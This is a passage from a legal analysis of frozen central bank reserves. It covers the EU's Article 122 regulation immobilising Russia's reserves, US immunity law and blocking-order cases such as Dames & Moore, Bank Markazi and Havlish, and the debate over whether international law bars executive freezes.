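The Council solved this by adopting a second ban under a different part of the EU treaties. It adopted *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025) on 12 December 2025, and the regulation came into force two days later. Its legal basis is Article 122(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the Council adopt "measures appropriate to the economic situation", in particular if there are severe difficulties in the supply of certain products, especially energy. Article 122 requires only a qualified majority, meaning at least 55 percent of member states with at least 65 percent of the EU's population. The European Parliament has no vote. Kreilinger (2025) explains in *Article 122 TFEU* that the Council decided by written procedure, without a formal meeting.

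Article 2 of the regulation prohibits any direct or indirect transfer of the assets or reserves of Russia's central bank, or of anyone acting for it or at its direction, such as the National Wealth Fund. In 2022 the Council had prohibited transactions related to managing the reserves. The new wording makes it clearer that the purpose is to keep the money where it is. Article 3 required custodians to report their holdings to the Commission by 14 March 2026 and to update the information every three months, except where other EU rules already required this.

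The Council described the ban as temporary, but it has no expiry date. Recital 28, in the preamble, gives three conditions for release, and Article 6 makes them binding. Russia must end its war against Ukraine. It must also pay enough reparations for Ukraine to be rebuilt without adverse economic or financial consequences for the EU. Finally, its actions must have "objectively ceased" to pose a serious risk of severe difficulties to the economies of the EU and its members.

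All three conditions must be met, and even then the freeze continues until the Commission proposes ending it and the Council agrees by qualified majority to amend the regulation. A large enough minority of member states can therefore keep the freeze in place, whereas under the sanctions rules one government could end it by refusing to renew it. The Commission must review the regulation by 31 December 2026 and every 12 months after that. The regulation operates alongside the 2022 ban and would hold the assets if that ban lapsed.

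Article 4 protects the custodians by barring anyone in the EU from satisfying a claim by Russia or its central bank over a contract that the freeze has affected, such as a claim for compensation because Euroclear did not pay. If the central bank sued Euroclear in Moscow and won, it could not collect in Belgium, because no court or authority in the EU may recognise or enforce such a judgment or arbitration award while the regulation is in force. If it is unclear whether Article 4 prohibits paying a claim, the claimant must prove that it does not.

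This protection has limits. The central bank can still ask a court to review whether a custodian's failure to perform a contract was lawful under the regulation, and it has gone to court over the freeze. The regulation also cannot stop a Russian court from seizing a European company's property in Russia. The Commission proposed letting European financial institutions claim damages in the EU for such retaliation by Russia. Mayer Brown notes that the Council left this out, although other EU sanctions regulations allow such claims.

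### Who owns the cash at Euroclear

The regulation does not change who holds title to the assets. Suppose Russia's central bank had a €1 billion government bond at Euroclear that matured after the freeze. The issuer paid Euroclear the full amount. Euroclear would normally have sent the money wherever the central bank asked, but the ban prevented this, so the cash stayed on Euroclear's balance sheet.

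In recital 26, the Council stated that the central bank's assets include a claim against the financial institution and that the regulation does not affect who owns that claim. It also stated that the accumulated cash balances are not the central bank's property and "do not constitute sovereign assets". These statements are consistent because, as with any cash deposit, Euroclear has €1 billion in cash and owes the central bank €1 billion. Under Article 2, custodians must manage this cash separately. In recital 28, the Council also called for rules on reimbursing the cash balances when the freeze ends, which implies that someone is owed the money.

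Still, the freeze has changed what the central bank holds, from a government bond to a claim against Euroclear that Euroclear is not allowed to pay. The bank did not choose this exchange and cannot reinvest the money. The distinction between Euroclear's cash and the bank's claim may also help the EU, because a government that wanted to use the cash could argue that it was using Euroclear's property and leaving Russia's claim untouched. A court might not treat recital 26 as settling who owns the cash, because recitals explain a regulation and help courts interpret it but do not create rules.

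### The dispute over Article 122

Hungary opposed the regulation and reserved the right to challenge it in the EU's courts. It argued that the Council was using an economic emergency power to avoid the unanimity that sanctions require. Its prime minister at the time, Viktor Orbán, called the step "unlawful". Belgium, Italy, Bulgaria and Malta voted for the regulation but, according to Kreilinger, reportedly added a statement to the Council's minutes that the decision should not become a precedent for avoiding unanimity in foreign policy.

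Some academic lawyers agree with Hungary about the legal basis. *From Security to Economics* (2025), on the German constitutional law site Verfassungsblog, argues that the freeze is still mainly a foreign policy measure, so the Council exceeded its treaty powers. Cristina Vanberghen, a former lecturer in EU law, called the use of Article 122 "constitutionally illegitimate and textually indefensible" in a critique reported by bne IntelliNews. A Völkerrechtsblog article on the proposed reparations loan argues more narrowly that the phrase "economic situation", though vague, clearly refers to conditions inside the EU, because Article 122 is in the part of the treaty on internal policies and mentions solidarity "between Member States".

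The Council seems to have prepared for this last objection, because nearly all the grounds it gave concern the EU's own economy. It said the war had reduced average annual growth in 2022–2023 by 1.9 percentage points in the median member state, compared with the Commission's forecast of autumn 2021. Governments had spent more than €365 billion between 2022 and 2024 to soften the effects of high energy prices. By September 2025 the EU was giving temporary protection to 4.3 million people who had fled Ukraine, and the Council cited estimates that hosting refugees could have cost more than €155 billion since 2022.

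These figures show that the war has been expensive for the EU, but not that returning the reserves would add to that expense. The Council relied on predictions for the second point. It argued that Russia would probably spend any money it recovered on the war, because its public finances had worsened in 2025. Some of the money could pay for sabotage, cyberattacks and other hostile acts inside the EU, which would damage the economy directly. The rest could prolong the war and oblige the EU to spend more on Ukraine. The Council added that a temporary, reversible freeze did not go further than necessary.

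Both predictions are plausible. Article 122 mentions energy shortages only as an example, so it does not limit the Council to them. The Council has also used it more freely in recent years. Kreilinger counts five regulations based on it between 2010 and 2022, then six in 2022 and 2023, mostly about energy. Two more followed in 2025, this one and a programme of defence loans.

The release conditions are harder for the Council to explain. If the purpose were only to protect the EU's economy, the third condition, that Russia no longer poses a serious economic risk, would seem to be enough. But the regulation also keeps the money frozen until Russia ends the war and pays reparations, demands that states normally make through foreign policy. The Council did tie the reparations to their financial consequences for the EU. However, EU courts look at a measure's main aim and content to decide whether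 it has the right legal basis, and the critics have a good argument that the main aim here is to put pressure on Russia.

Earlier litigation offered little guidance when the Council acted. In August 2025, the European Parliament had asked the EU's Court of Justice to annul the defence loan programme. Parliament supported the loans but objected to the use of Article 122. Exxon's challenge to an energy measure was also pending, and Poland had withdrawn its own challenge. Annulling the December regulation would not necessarily release the reserves, because the 2022 ban would still apply as long as all the member states kept renewing it.

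## Why immunity statutes leave blocking orders untouched

In February 2022, Russia's central bank lost the use of its American reserves but kept its immunity. Section 1611(b)(1) of the 1976 Act would have protected the reserves from a creditor trying to collect a judgment against Russia in a New York court, just as it had before the freeze. The Act's wording and history explain how the freeze and the immunity could coexist.

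### The words of the statute

Section 1609 of the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act makes a foreign state's property immune from "attachment arrest and execution". Arrest is a maritime law term for a court's seizure of a ship to secure a claim. Brunk argues that all three words refer to actions against property that arise out of or relate to judicial proceedings. OFAC's directive against Russia's central bank is not such an action, because when OFAC issued it, nobody was suing the bank for the money or trying to collect a judgment from it.

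Section 1611(a) of the Act also supports this reading. It protects the money of certain international organisations from "attachment or any other judicial process". The word "other" implies that Congress thought of attachment as one kind of judicial process.

Reading "attachment" to include a freeze is hard to reconcile with the rest of American law, even though the two often have the same effect of stopping the owner from emptying the account. On that reading, section 1609 would forbid the president to block almost any foreign government's property. Congress plainly believes that he may block it, because the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act lets some victims of terrorism collect from the "blocked assets" of states that sponsor it. That provision would have no effect if the president could not block those states' assets.

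Immunity may matter more when the government itself goes to court. Brunk thinks it would apply if the United States tried to take Russia's reserves by civil forfeiture, in which the government asks a judge to transfer property connected with wrongdoing. Ostrander describes how prosecutors used forfeiture in 2023 to take $5.4 million linked to sanctions violations by Konstantin Malofeyev, a Russian businessman, and send it to Ukraine. As a private person, Malofeyev could not plead sovereign immunity as a central bank could, so the government is in a stronger position against reserves when it stays out of court.

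The UN convention has the same limit. It protects state property from "measures of constraint in connection with proceedings before a court". In its 1991 commentary, the International Law Commission, which prepared the draft, explained that it chose a general term because national laws allow such different measures, and it gave attachment, arrest and execution as examples. It also confined the rule to measures linked to a judicial proceeding. A finance ministry that freezes an account when no case is pending therefore does not breach this part of the convention, although some lawyers believe other rules of international law forbid it.

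### What Congress changed in 1976

Before the 1976 Act, a foreign government sued by a creditor could ask the State Department for help. If the department agreed, it sent the court a "suggestion of immunity", which judges followed. This exposed the department to diplomatic pressure, and it sometimes supported immunity in commercial cases where its own policy since 1952 was to refuse. When it made no suggestion, judges had to decide the question themselves. Section 1602 ended this practice by assigning immunity claims to the courts.

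Congress thus took away the executive's control over private lawsuits but left its power to freeze assets unchanged. Presidents then held that power under the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, which by that time covered peacetime emergencies as well as war. Fourteen months after the 1976 Act, Congress limited the older law to wartime and passed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act for other emergencies. The new law made exceptions for personal communications and many humanitarian donations, but not for central banks, even though Congress had recently given them special immunity.

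Congress may never have considered the two laws together, so it would be wrong to infer a deliberate choice about reserves from its silence. The laws are also in some tension, because Congress protected central banks from creditors partly to keep reserves in the United States, and fear of a freeze gives a central bank just as good a reason as fear of creditors to put its money elsewhere. That is an argument for changing the law, but a judge would still have to apply statutes that restrict attachment and allow the president to prohibit transactions.

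### The president cancels an attachment

The Supreme Court soon had to decide whether a court's attachment or a president's blocking order prevails when both cover the same property. On 14 November 1979, ten days after militants seized the American embassy in Tehran and took hostages, President Carter blocked the Iranian government's property in the United States, including its central bank's. Treasury regulations voided any attachment of this property made without a licence. The Treasury then licensed creditors to sue Iran and attach its property before judgment, but it did not let them collect, and it kept the right to revoke the licence.

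One of these creditors was Dames & Moore, an engineering company that claimed about $3.4 million for studying possible sites for an Iranian nuclear power plant. It sued in December 1979, and a federal court in California attached property of several Iranian banks. In January 1981 the United States agreed to end such lawsuits, send the claims to a new international tribunal and arrange for the return of Iranian assets, and Iran released the hostages. Carter cancelled the attachments and ordered the banks that held the assets to transfer them to the New York Fed. The company sued again to stop this.

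In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld Carter's orders. The company argued that the emergency powers let a president freeze foreign property but not cancel attachments and send the property away. The Court replied that the statute allows the president to "nullify" and "void" rights in foreign property and to "compel" its transfer. It also reasoned that a freeze is meant to give the president a "bargaining chip" in dealing with a hostile country, which he would lose if each creditor could tie up a share of the assets. The company had known from the start that its attachment depended on a licence the government could revoke.

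No justice disputed the president's power to cancel the attachments, though Justice Lewis Powell would have left open whether the creditors could claim compensation for losing them. The Court found no clear authority in the emergency statute for the order suspending the lawsuits themselves, and relied instead on Congress's long acceptance of similar settlements.

Creditors who attach frozen property can keep their attachments only as long as the executive allows. Iran recovered its money through an agreement between governments.

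### How a freeze can remove immunity

Sudan's central bank lost money at the New York Fed because the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act lets some creditors collect from blocked assets. According to Ostrander, such a creditor needs a judgment against a "terrorist party" on a claim arising from terrorism. That party can be a terrorist, a terrorist organisation or a state that the United States has designated as a sponsor of terrorism. The assets must be blocked and belong to that party or its "agency or instrumentality". The creditor can collect compensatory damages from them, but not punitive damages.

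The Act overrides central bank immunity because it applies "notwithstanding any other provision of law". Suppose the United States had designated the home state of our central bank as a sponsor of terrorism and fully blocked the $10 billion. A family with a terrorism judgment against that state could collect from the account, but the port builder still could not, because its claim is for an unpaid construction bill. Before the president blocked the account, the family would have faced the same immunity as the port builder.

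Iran's central bank, Bank Markazi, lost about $1.75 billion in this kind of sequence. It held bonds in a Citibank account in New York through a chain of European intermediaries. President Obama blocked the Iranian government's property, including the central bank's, in February 2012. More than a thousand people had terrorism judgments against Iran, many of them over the 1983 bombing that killed 241 American servicemen in Beirut, and they wanted the bonds. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act gave them a good argument, but the intermediaries left room to dispute whose assets the bonds were.

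In August 2012 Congress passed a statute for this one dispute. It identified the assets by the docket number of the creditors' lawsuit and made them available to the creditors regardless of immunity law. The court only had to find that Iran had the beneficial interest in the bonds and that nobody else had a constitutionally protected interest in them. Bank Markazi argued that Congress had decided a pending case, which is the job of judges. In *Bank Markazi v. Peterson* (2016), the Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to two. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote for the majority that Congress may change the law that governs a pending case, and that Congress and the president had long controlled the immunity of foreign states' property. Chief Justice Roberts dissented, arguing that a law designed to let one side win is not really a law for courts to apply.

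Brunk distinguishes Obama's blocking order in the case, which did not involve immunity, from the court's order to pay the creditors, which did. Congress permitted the payment, but that does not show that it complied with international law. Iran later took the dispute to the International Court of Justice.

Creditors can use the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act only against blocked assets, so the government can also prevent them from collecting under the Act by lifting the block. According to Mealey's *Victims Of Taliban Attack Cannot Use Bank's Assets To Satisfy $138M Judgment* (2025), the Second Circuit refused to let victims of a 2016 Taliban attack collect from a bank account because the account was no longer blocked.

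### The dispute over Afghanistan's reserves

The United States used both techniques on the roughly $7 billion of Afghan reserves in New York. OFAC licensed half for transfer to the Swiss fund. Ostrander explains that this half remained immune because licensed assets are not "blocked" under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act. The other $3.5 billion stayed blocked, which gave creditors a chance of reaching it.

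These creditors include families of people killed on 11 September 2001. Brunk puts one of the judgments against the Taliban, in *Havlish v. Bin-Laden*, at $6.8 billion. Another group sued over the 1998 bombings of the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania. They had no judgment yet and wanted an attachment to keep the money in New York until they got one.

Both groups had a judgment or claim against the Taliban, but the money belonged to the central bank, so they had to show that the bank was the Taliban's agency or instrumentality. In February 2023, two federal judges in New York ruled against them. Judge George Daniels reasoned that finding the Taliban in control of the bank would imply that the Taliban was Afghanistan's government, and the Constitution leaves the recognition of governments to the president. In the embassy case, Judge Valerie Caproni found that the bank had relaxed its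 controls in ways that let the Taliban commit financial misconduct, but that this did not make the bank an arm of the Taliban.

The Second Circuit (2025) decided the appeals together on 26 August 2025. *Havlish v. Taliban*, a commentary on the Transnational Litigation Blog (TLB), explains that the creditors won an important point when the court held that the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act removes immunity from suit as well as from execution. Judge Daniels had thought it removed only immunity from execution. But the majority held that judges must assess the bank's status as of the day the government blocked the assets, which it put at 15 August 2021, when Kabul fell. The Taliban did not yet control the central bank, so the bank was not its instrumentality and the money remained immune.

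Judge Richard Sullivan dissented on this point. He found nothing in the Act that fixed the bank's status as of the blocking date, and he thought the majority's rule worked against Congress's aim of making more money available to victims. The majority answered that a terrorist group cannot have used an institution's assets for terrorism if it took over the institution after the government blocked them. That makes sense as policy, but the words of the Act support Sullivan at least as well as the majority, since they refer only to the blocked assets of a terrorist party's agency or instrumentality.

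TLB prefers a different ground for the same result, which is that Congress is unlikely to have expected a central bank to be an instrumentality of both a foreign state and a terrorist organisation that is not itself that state. If the president wanted the creditors to have the money, he could designate Afghanistan as a sponsor of terrorism. He might also have to briefly lift and reimpose the block, so that Afghanistan already had that status when the assets were blocked. The executive therefore has considerable influence over whether frozen reserves are immune, even though it does not decide the lawsuits.

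The judges also disagreed about whether Afghanistan was still a "foreign state". If it was not, its central bank would have no immunity under the 1976 Act. Two of the three held that the president's recognition of Afghanistan settled the question, even though the United States does not recognise the Taliban as its government. Sullivan considered the country "more akin to a failed state". TLB argues that both positions are wrong. It considers Afghanistan a state because the country belongs to the United Nations and deals with other countries, but argues that courts should reach that conclusion for themselves when they interpret a statute. The majority's approach gives the executive back some of the influence over immunity that Congress took from the State Department in 1976.

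In March 2026 the full Second Circuit refused to rehear the case by eight votes to five. TLB's *Havlish v. Taliban* (2026) describes a new argument from Judge Steven Menashi, who dissented. He thought the central bank had ceased to be an organ of the Afghan state because the Taliban had installed its own officials and prevented women from working there. TLB objects that governments often make central banks independent on purpose, so weak state control is a poor reason for denying immunity. It argues that judges should instead ask whether the bank still performs sovereign functions such as monetary policy. This seems right, and it is close to the Second Circuit's reasoning about Argentina, where the central bank kept its immunity despite heavy government control.

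The creditors then turned to the Supreme Court, where Justice Sonia Sotomayor gave them until 31 August 2026 to ask for review, according to the docket for *Fiona Havlish, et al., Applicants v. The Taliban, et al* (2026). In October the attorneys general of 30 states filed a brief supporting them, according to NewsRadio 600 WMT's *Iowa Leading Coalition of States* (2026). The states put the creditors' judgments at roughly $17 billion, almost five times the $3.5 billion in dispute. On the Second Circuit's reading, the timing of the freeze decides who can claim that money. The states said that the Treasury had frozen the reserves eight days before the Taliban installed its government and took over the central bank.

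Afghanistan's central bank kept title to the blocked half of the money by defeating the creditors, but the freeze still prevents it from spending that half. The Swiss fund had paid the bank nothing when TLB discussed the 2025 ruling, because the American government insisted that the bank first show that it was free from political interference.

### Orders that keep creditors out

A president can also use emergency powers to shield a foreign government's money from its creditors. President Bush did this for Iraq on 22 May 2003, after the American-led invasion. The country had large debts, and its oil revenue was to go into a new Development Fund for Iraq, with an account at the New York Fed. Bush declared that the threat of attachment was a national emergency because it endangered reconstruction. Executive Order 13303 prohibited any judicial process against the fund, Iraqi oil or the proceeds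 of its sale, and declared any such process void.

Executive Order 13364 extended this protection to the Central Bank of Iraq's property in November 2004. The bank presumably had immunity for most of its reserves already, but the order meant it did not have to prove this for each account. Neither order froze the fund. The occupation authority spent from it until the end of June 2004, and Iraq's own government controlled it afterwards. President Obama ended the protection in 2014.

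On 9 January 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14373, *Safeguarding Venezuelan Oil Revenue* (2026), which both freezes and protects from creditors the money that the US government holds in designated Treasury accounts for Venezuela's government, central bank or state oil company. The money comes from sales of Venezuelan natural resources, or from sales to Venezuela of diluents, the liquids that thin its heavy oil. As in Iraq's case, the emergency was the threat of attachment. Trump found that creditors' claims would interfere with American efforts to stabilise Venezuela, and so with goals such as reducing illegal immigration and drug trafficking.

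Unless the government authorises otherwise, section 3 prohibits and voids "any attachment, judgment, decree, lien, execution, garnishment, or other judicial process" against the money and forbids anyone to transfer, withdraw or otherwise deal in it. Under section 5, the Treasury must label the money as Venezuela's sovereign property and pay it out as the Secretary of State determines. Mayer Brown's *New Executive Order Shields Venezuelan Oil Revenue in US Government Custody* (2026) says the order "effectively centralizes US government control" over the funds. Venezuela has title and very strong protection from creditors, but the Secretary of State decides when it can spend the money and on what.

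Trump also made findings that would help the government in an immunity case. He determined that the money belongs to Venezuela, that nobody has used it or will use it for commercial activity in the United States, and that Venezuela did not waive immunity by leaving it with the Treasury. These findings correspond to the ordinary rules for state property in section 1610. They could matter because the presumption that protects accounts in a central bank's name might not cover this money, which is in Treasury accounts. But a president's opinion on commercial use should not bind a judge, since Congress gave immunity decisions to the courts in 1976.

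The ban on judicial process has a firmer basis, because it relies on the emergency powers that the Supreme Court upheld in *Dames & Moore*. Creditors could point out that the attachments in that case depended on revocable licences from the start, unlike a right acquired before the order. Victims of terrorism might also argue that the money is "blocked" because the order bars every unauthorised transfer, and that it therefore falls within the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act. They would still have to show that the money belonged to a terrorist party or its instrumentality.

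| Case | What the court could do | What the executive did | Who had use of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, 1979–81 | Attach property before judgment, under a revocable licence | Froze the property, then cancelled the attachments and ordered its transfer | Nobody during the freeze; later Iran received part, and part paid or secured American claims |
| Iraq, 2003–14 | Nothing against the protected property without authorisation | Voided judicial process but did not freeze the fund | The occupation authority, then Iraq's government |
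| Iran, 2012–16 | Give the bonds to terrorism creditors, once Congress had removed the obstacles | Blocked the bonds | Nobody during the freeze; later the creditors |
| Afghanistan, since 2021 | Nothing against the blocked $3.5 billion, under the 2025 appeal ruling | Froze about $7 billion and licensed the transfer of half | The Swiss fund controls half; nobody can use the rest |
| Venezuela, since January 2026 | Nothing without authorisation | Voided judicial process and barred unauthorised transfers | Whomever the Secretary of State selects |

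## Whether international law forbids executive freezes, and who can decide

American law lets the president freeze a foreign central bank's reserves, but a state can obey its own law and still break international law. The UN convention on immunity does not settle whether a freeze breaks international law, because it covers only court proceedings and its preamble leaves other matters to customary international law. Custom consists of unwritten rules that bind states because states generally follow a practice and believe that the law requires it (*opinio juris*). Lawyers disagree about whether custom restrains a foreign government as well as its courts, and until 2026 no central bank seems to have asked a court to rule that a freeze had breached its immunity.

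### Courts only, or every organ of the state

Brunk and Tom Ruys hold that immunity protects a state only from foreign courts, and Philippa Webb agrees more tentatively. Their best evidence is the wording of the UN convention, the European Convention on State Immunity of 1972 and most national immunity statutes, which refer to courts, proceedings or judgments. Hardly any of these texts could be read as restraining a finance ministry. In the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Recent Scholarship on Sovereign Immunity from Executive Measures* (2025), Brunk restated her view that customary law, like American immunity law, limits only the courts.

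The International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states, gave this view some support in 2012. In a case that Germany brought against Italy, it described the rules of immunity as "procedural in character" and confined them to whether one state's courts may exercise jurisdiction over another state. But that case was about lawsuits, so the judges had no reason to consider what a minister may do. A leading treatise, *Oppenheim's International Law*, supports the view more directly. According to Letzler (2024), in *Dignity and Embarrassment*, Robert Jennings and Arthur Watts wrote in the treatise that a host state may temporarily seize a foreign state's property, restrict dealings in it or tax it, provided the host state does not act arbitrarily and respects the rules that protect foreigners' private property.

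Jean-Marc Thouvenin and Victor Grandaubert think that immunity covers constraint by any organ of the host state, whether judicial, executive or legislative. *Illegal, Unless* (Van der Horst, 2023) applies their argument to Russia. The argument's first step is that the treaties' silence about ministers does not amount to permission. According to its official commentary, the European convention does not deal with how administrative authorities treat foreign states, and the UN convention expressly leaves room for custom. On this reading, the drafters codified the law concerning courts and left the rest unchanged.

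These writers base the rest of their argument on the sovereign equality of states, which the ICJ described in 2012 as the source of immunity. Under an old Latin maxim, equals have no authority over one another, and the maxim isn't limited to judges. If a judge in New York may not tie up $2 billion of a central bank's money for the port builder, which has proved its claim, it seems odd that an official may tie up all $10 billion without a hearing. Van der Horst adds that states have kept more of their immunity from execution than of their immunity from suit, which suggests that interference with property is the more serious intrusion. Interference with foreign reserves also affects monetary policy, one of a state's most sovereign functions.

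Ruys objects that a rule inspired by sovereign equality may be narrower than the principle itself. Van der Horst replies that nobody is equating the two, since the principle is only the foundation from which the rules derive. This does not really meet the objection, because sovereign equality can explain why states have immunity but not how far it extends. For example, states have accepted many exceptions for commercial dealings that nobody could have worked out from the principle.

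Lawyers also disagree about what immunity is for, so its purpose does not settle whether it covers executive freezes. Moiseienko (2023), in *Legal*, sets out two possibilities. If immunity from execution exists to reduce friction between states, there is no reason to treat a minister's freeze differently from a judge's. If it exists because it is a particular affront for one state's courts to judge another state, it does not cover freezes by ministers. Letzler prefers the second kind of explanation, tracing immunity to the equality and dignity of states and the avoidance of embarrassment.

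States also have a practical reason to restrain judges more than ministers, even if the purpose is to reduce friction. A private creditor who attaches a central bank's account can start a dispute that neither government wanted, as the State Department knew well before 1976, while a government that freezes the account has chosen to start one. The freeze is no less harmful to its target, but this difference explains why states might have agreed to limit their courts while leaving their governments free to impose freezes.

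Another argument is that the UN convention itself covers freezes, because the agency imposing them acts as a court. The convention defines a court as any organ "entitled to exercise judicial functions", and according to the International Law Commission's commentary, these functions may include deciding questions of law and fact. When OFAC restricted Russia's central bank, it found that the bank was part of the Russian government. But Letzler points out that President Biden's order had already said so, and that OFAC held no proceeding to establish it. OFAC's licensing procedure is more like a court's work, but it grants permission rather than imposing constraints. Moiseienko finds no authority for treating sanctions as a judicial function, and few people on either side of the debate rely on this argument.

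Moiseienko calls the wider question "finely balanced". He leans towards the view that immunity concerns only courts, but thinks "it would take a brave legal counsel" to advise a government to freeze a central bank's assets on that basis alone. That seems a fair assessment of the arguments from text and principle. Customary international law, however, depends on what states do and say, and there is little record of either.

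### What governments have done and said

Governments have frozen central bank assets fairly often. The United States has frozen those of Iran, Syria, Venezuela and Afghanistan, and the EU froze those of Syria and Iran in 2012. More than 30 states took part in the measures against Russia. States appear to consider this practice lawful, but the Russian case is poor evidence of that. A government would have acted the same way whether it believed that immunity did not apply or that Russia's invasion excused a breach of it. The earlier freezes are better evidence, though most of them were American.

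The reaction of other states therefore matters. If a state freezes another's reserves and nobody objects on grounds of immunity, that suggests states do not think immunity is at stake. Brunk argues that this is roughly what happened. Moiseienko agrees that complaints about immunity have been less prominent than one would expect, but he does not think they were absent. Russia took about half a year to object expressly on grounds of immunity.

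The best evidence against Brunk is a complaint by Iran and the resolutions that followed it. After President Obama blocked the property of Iran's central bank in February 2012, Iran's delegate complained to the Asian-African Legal Consultative Organization (AALCO), an intergovernmental body with 48 member states. He said the blocking broke international rules on the immunity of states and their property, and cited the UN convention's article on central banks. AALCO then adopted a resolution condemning restrictive measures against states, especially where central banks face "sanctions which violate immunity of State and its properties". It adopted the same paragraphs at its next two annual meetings.

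How much this proves depends on what Iran was protesting. The delegate objected to the blocking order, which the president had issued without any court. But the order also turned the money into "blocked assets" that people with terrorism judgments could collect under American law, so the objection may have been partly to what the courts would do next. In Iran's later protests, objections to the freeze are even harder to separate from objections to what the courts did. Iran made its most formal protest in 2016, after the Supreme Court had let creditors take the bonds in *Bank Markazi v. Peterson*, and complained that Congress and other branches were waiving the immunity of foreign states. At about the same time, the Non-Aligned Movement, representing 120 states, condemned the lawsuits and the confiscation of foreign assets together with the American government's unlawful holding of them.

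The AALCO resolutions are the clearest of these texts because they refer to sanctions rather than lawsuits. They could mean that all sanctions on central banks violate immunity, or they could condemn only those that do. Either way, a large group of states, most of which had no money at stake, associated sanctions on central banks with a breach of immunity. Moiseienko's observation that unaffected states have expressed no such concern is therefore slightly overstated.

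Other protests are weaker evidence against the legality of freezes than they first appear. A Chinese spokesperson called the freezing of Afghanistan's reserves "an illegal act akin to banditry" but did not mention immunity. Venezuela's foreign minister did, but in a statement mainly about sanctions as a crime against humanity. When the UN General Assembly debated reparations for Ukraine in November 2022, the United Arab Emirates and Sri Lanka raised sovereign immunity out of concern that the resolution might lead to Russia's assets being used to pay. Russia's joint declarations with China, Iran and Nicaragua likewise object to the seizure of state property. These objections to using or seizing assets are consistent with the view that freezes are lawful and confiscation is not.

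The governments that impose freezes have also been careful. The EU maintains that its sanctions comply with international law, but it has not publicly explained whether immunity applies to them. According to a leaked paper from an EU Council working party, immunity does not prohibit proportionate administrative measures that are "temporary, reversible and not confiscatory". That could mean either that immunity does not cover such measures or that it covers them but allows an exception. A committee of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly did say that immunity gives no protection from executive measures, but the assembly based its resolution on countermeasures instead.

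Supporters of the wider immunity take this caution as a sign that governments do not really believe immunity is irrelevant. The United States, Britain and the EU's members may instead be cautious because they hold reserves and other property abroad and do not want to announce that any host state is free to freeze them.

National immunity laws are weak evidence that international law forbids executive freezes. Countries often protect central banks to attract their deposits or on condition of reciprocity, and Letzler points out that when a country acts from self-interest or courtesy, its actions show little about what it thinks international law requires.

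### Cases about documents, land and ministers

No court has ruled on whether a freeze of reserves breaches immunity, so both sides rely on cases about other issues. One is *Controller and Auditor-General v Sir Ronald Davison*, which New Zealand's Court of Appeal decided in 1996. The government had appointed Davison to investigate alleged tax fraud involving the Cook Islands, and he wanted documents that belonged to the Cook Islands but were held by its auditors. The auditors argued that sovereign immunity stopped him from demanding them. All the judges ruled against the auditors, partly because the documents concerned commercial transactions, but none suggested that immunity was irrelevant on the ground that Davison's inquiry was not a court.

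The case resembles a freeze in that the official was giving orders to a third party that held a foreign state's property. Otherwise it is weak support. The judges did not need to decide whether immunity extends to the executive, because they found that immunity would not have helped the Cook Islands anyway. A commission of inquiry that summons witnesses and demands evidence is also much closer to a court than OFAC is.

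A better example comes from Austria. Vienna's transport agency needed a right of way to run an underground line beneath a foreign state's diplomatic building. The foreign ministry's legal adviser thought that the treaty on diplomatic relations did not apply, because the tunnel would not affect the premises. He advised that the agency could start expropriation proceedings before an administrative authority, but that state immunity would bar enforcement of the result. The authority therefore could not register the right of way unless the foreign state agreed to a settlement. Here an executive body held back because of immunity, which is the kind of practice that Thouvenin and Grandaubert need to support their argument. But it is only one instance, and it involved a formal proceeding between two parties over land.

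The ICJ came close to deciding the question in *Timor-Leste v. Australia*. In 2013 Australian intelligence officers seized documents from the office of a lawyer working for Timor-Leste, which argued that the documents belonged to it and were immune. As Moiseienko recounts, Australia replied that international law already has a regime, diplomatic inviolability, that forbids all interference with the property it covers, and that if immunity also restrained the executive, all state property would have the protection of an embassy. The two governments settled before the Court could rule.

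Australia's pleading is one of the few times a government has openly said that immunity does not cover executive action. Australia was defending itself, but so was every state that has argued the opposite. Its argument is good if an immunity that covered executive action would be absolute. An immunity with exceptions that inviolability lacks could give reserves some protection from the executive, but much less than an embassy has.

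The phrase van der Horst relies on most comes from two other ICJ cases. In 2002 the Court held that Belgium had wronged the Democratic Republic of the Congo by issuing an arrest warrant for its foreign minister, whose immunity and inviolability protected him against "any act of authority of another State which would hinder him" in his duties. In 2008, in a case between Djibouti and France, it said that the test for a head of state was whether he had faced a "constraining act of authority". Van der Horst reasons that a minister's immunity belongs to his state, so the same test should apply to the state's central bank. A freeze constrains the bank and hinders it in managing the currency.

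This analogy also lets van der Horst answer the objection that a blocking order binds only the custodian and requires nothing of anyone in Moscow. The Belgian warrant did not bind anyone in the Congo either, but issuing it was still a violation.

Moiseienko is not persuaded, because the Court was discussing immunity and inviolability together, and ministers and heads of state have both, while reserves do not have inviolability. He attributes the 2008 wording to a "momentary lapse" in drafting. Investigating judges had also issued both the Belgian warrant and the French summons to Djibouti's president. The Court had no executive act before it in either case, so its remarks cannot carry much weight on whether the executive is bound.

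### Where the argument starts

Because there is so little evidence, the answer depends largely on who has to produce it. If one starts from territorial sovereignty, the principle that a state governs what happens on its own territory, the United States may regulate the $10 billion in New York unless the central bank proves that a rule forbids it. A few resolutions, an Austrian legal opinion and some remarks by judges in New Zealand are unlikely to be enough. If one starts from sovereign equality instead, the United States may not exercise authority over another state's property unless a rule permits it, so it must show that freezes are widely accepted. That would be difficult given the same limited evidence and the protests from Iran and AALCO.

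Both sides can cite the ICJ. In the *Asylum* case of 1950, it would not accept an exception to territorial sovereignty without a legal basis for it in the particular case. In 2012 it called exceptions to immunity departures from sovereign equality, but it also recognised that immunity is a departure from territorial sovereignty. The Court has never said how to balance sovereign equality and territorial sovereignty for executive measures.

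Territorial sovereignty seems the better starting point for ordinary property. A foreign state that buys an office block must follow local building rules, and a foreign central bank that buys bonds must follow local securities rules. Nobody thinks the host state needs special permission to apply these rules. But these examples are not conclusive, because states have often exempted one another from taxes, sometimes on grounds of immunity, even though taxation involves no court. A rule that applies to all holders of securities is also rather different from an order aimed at one country.

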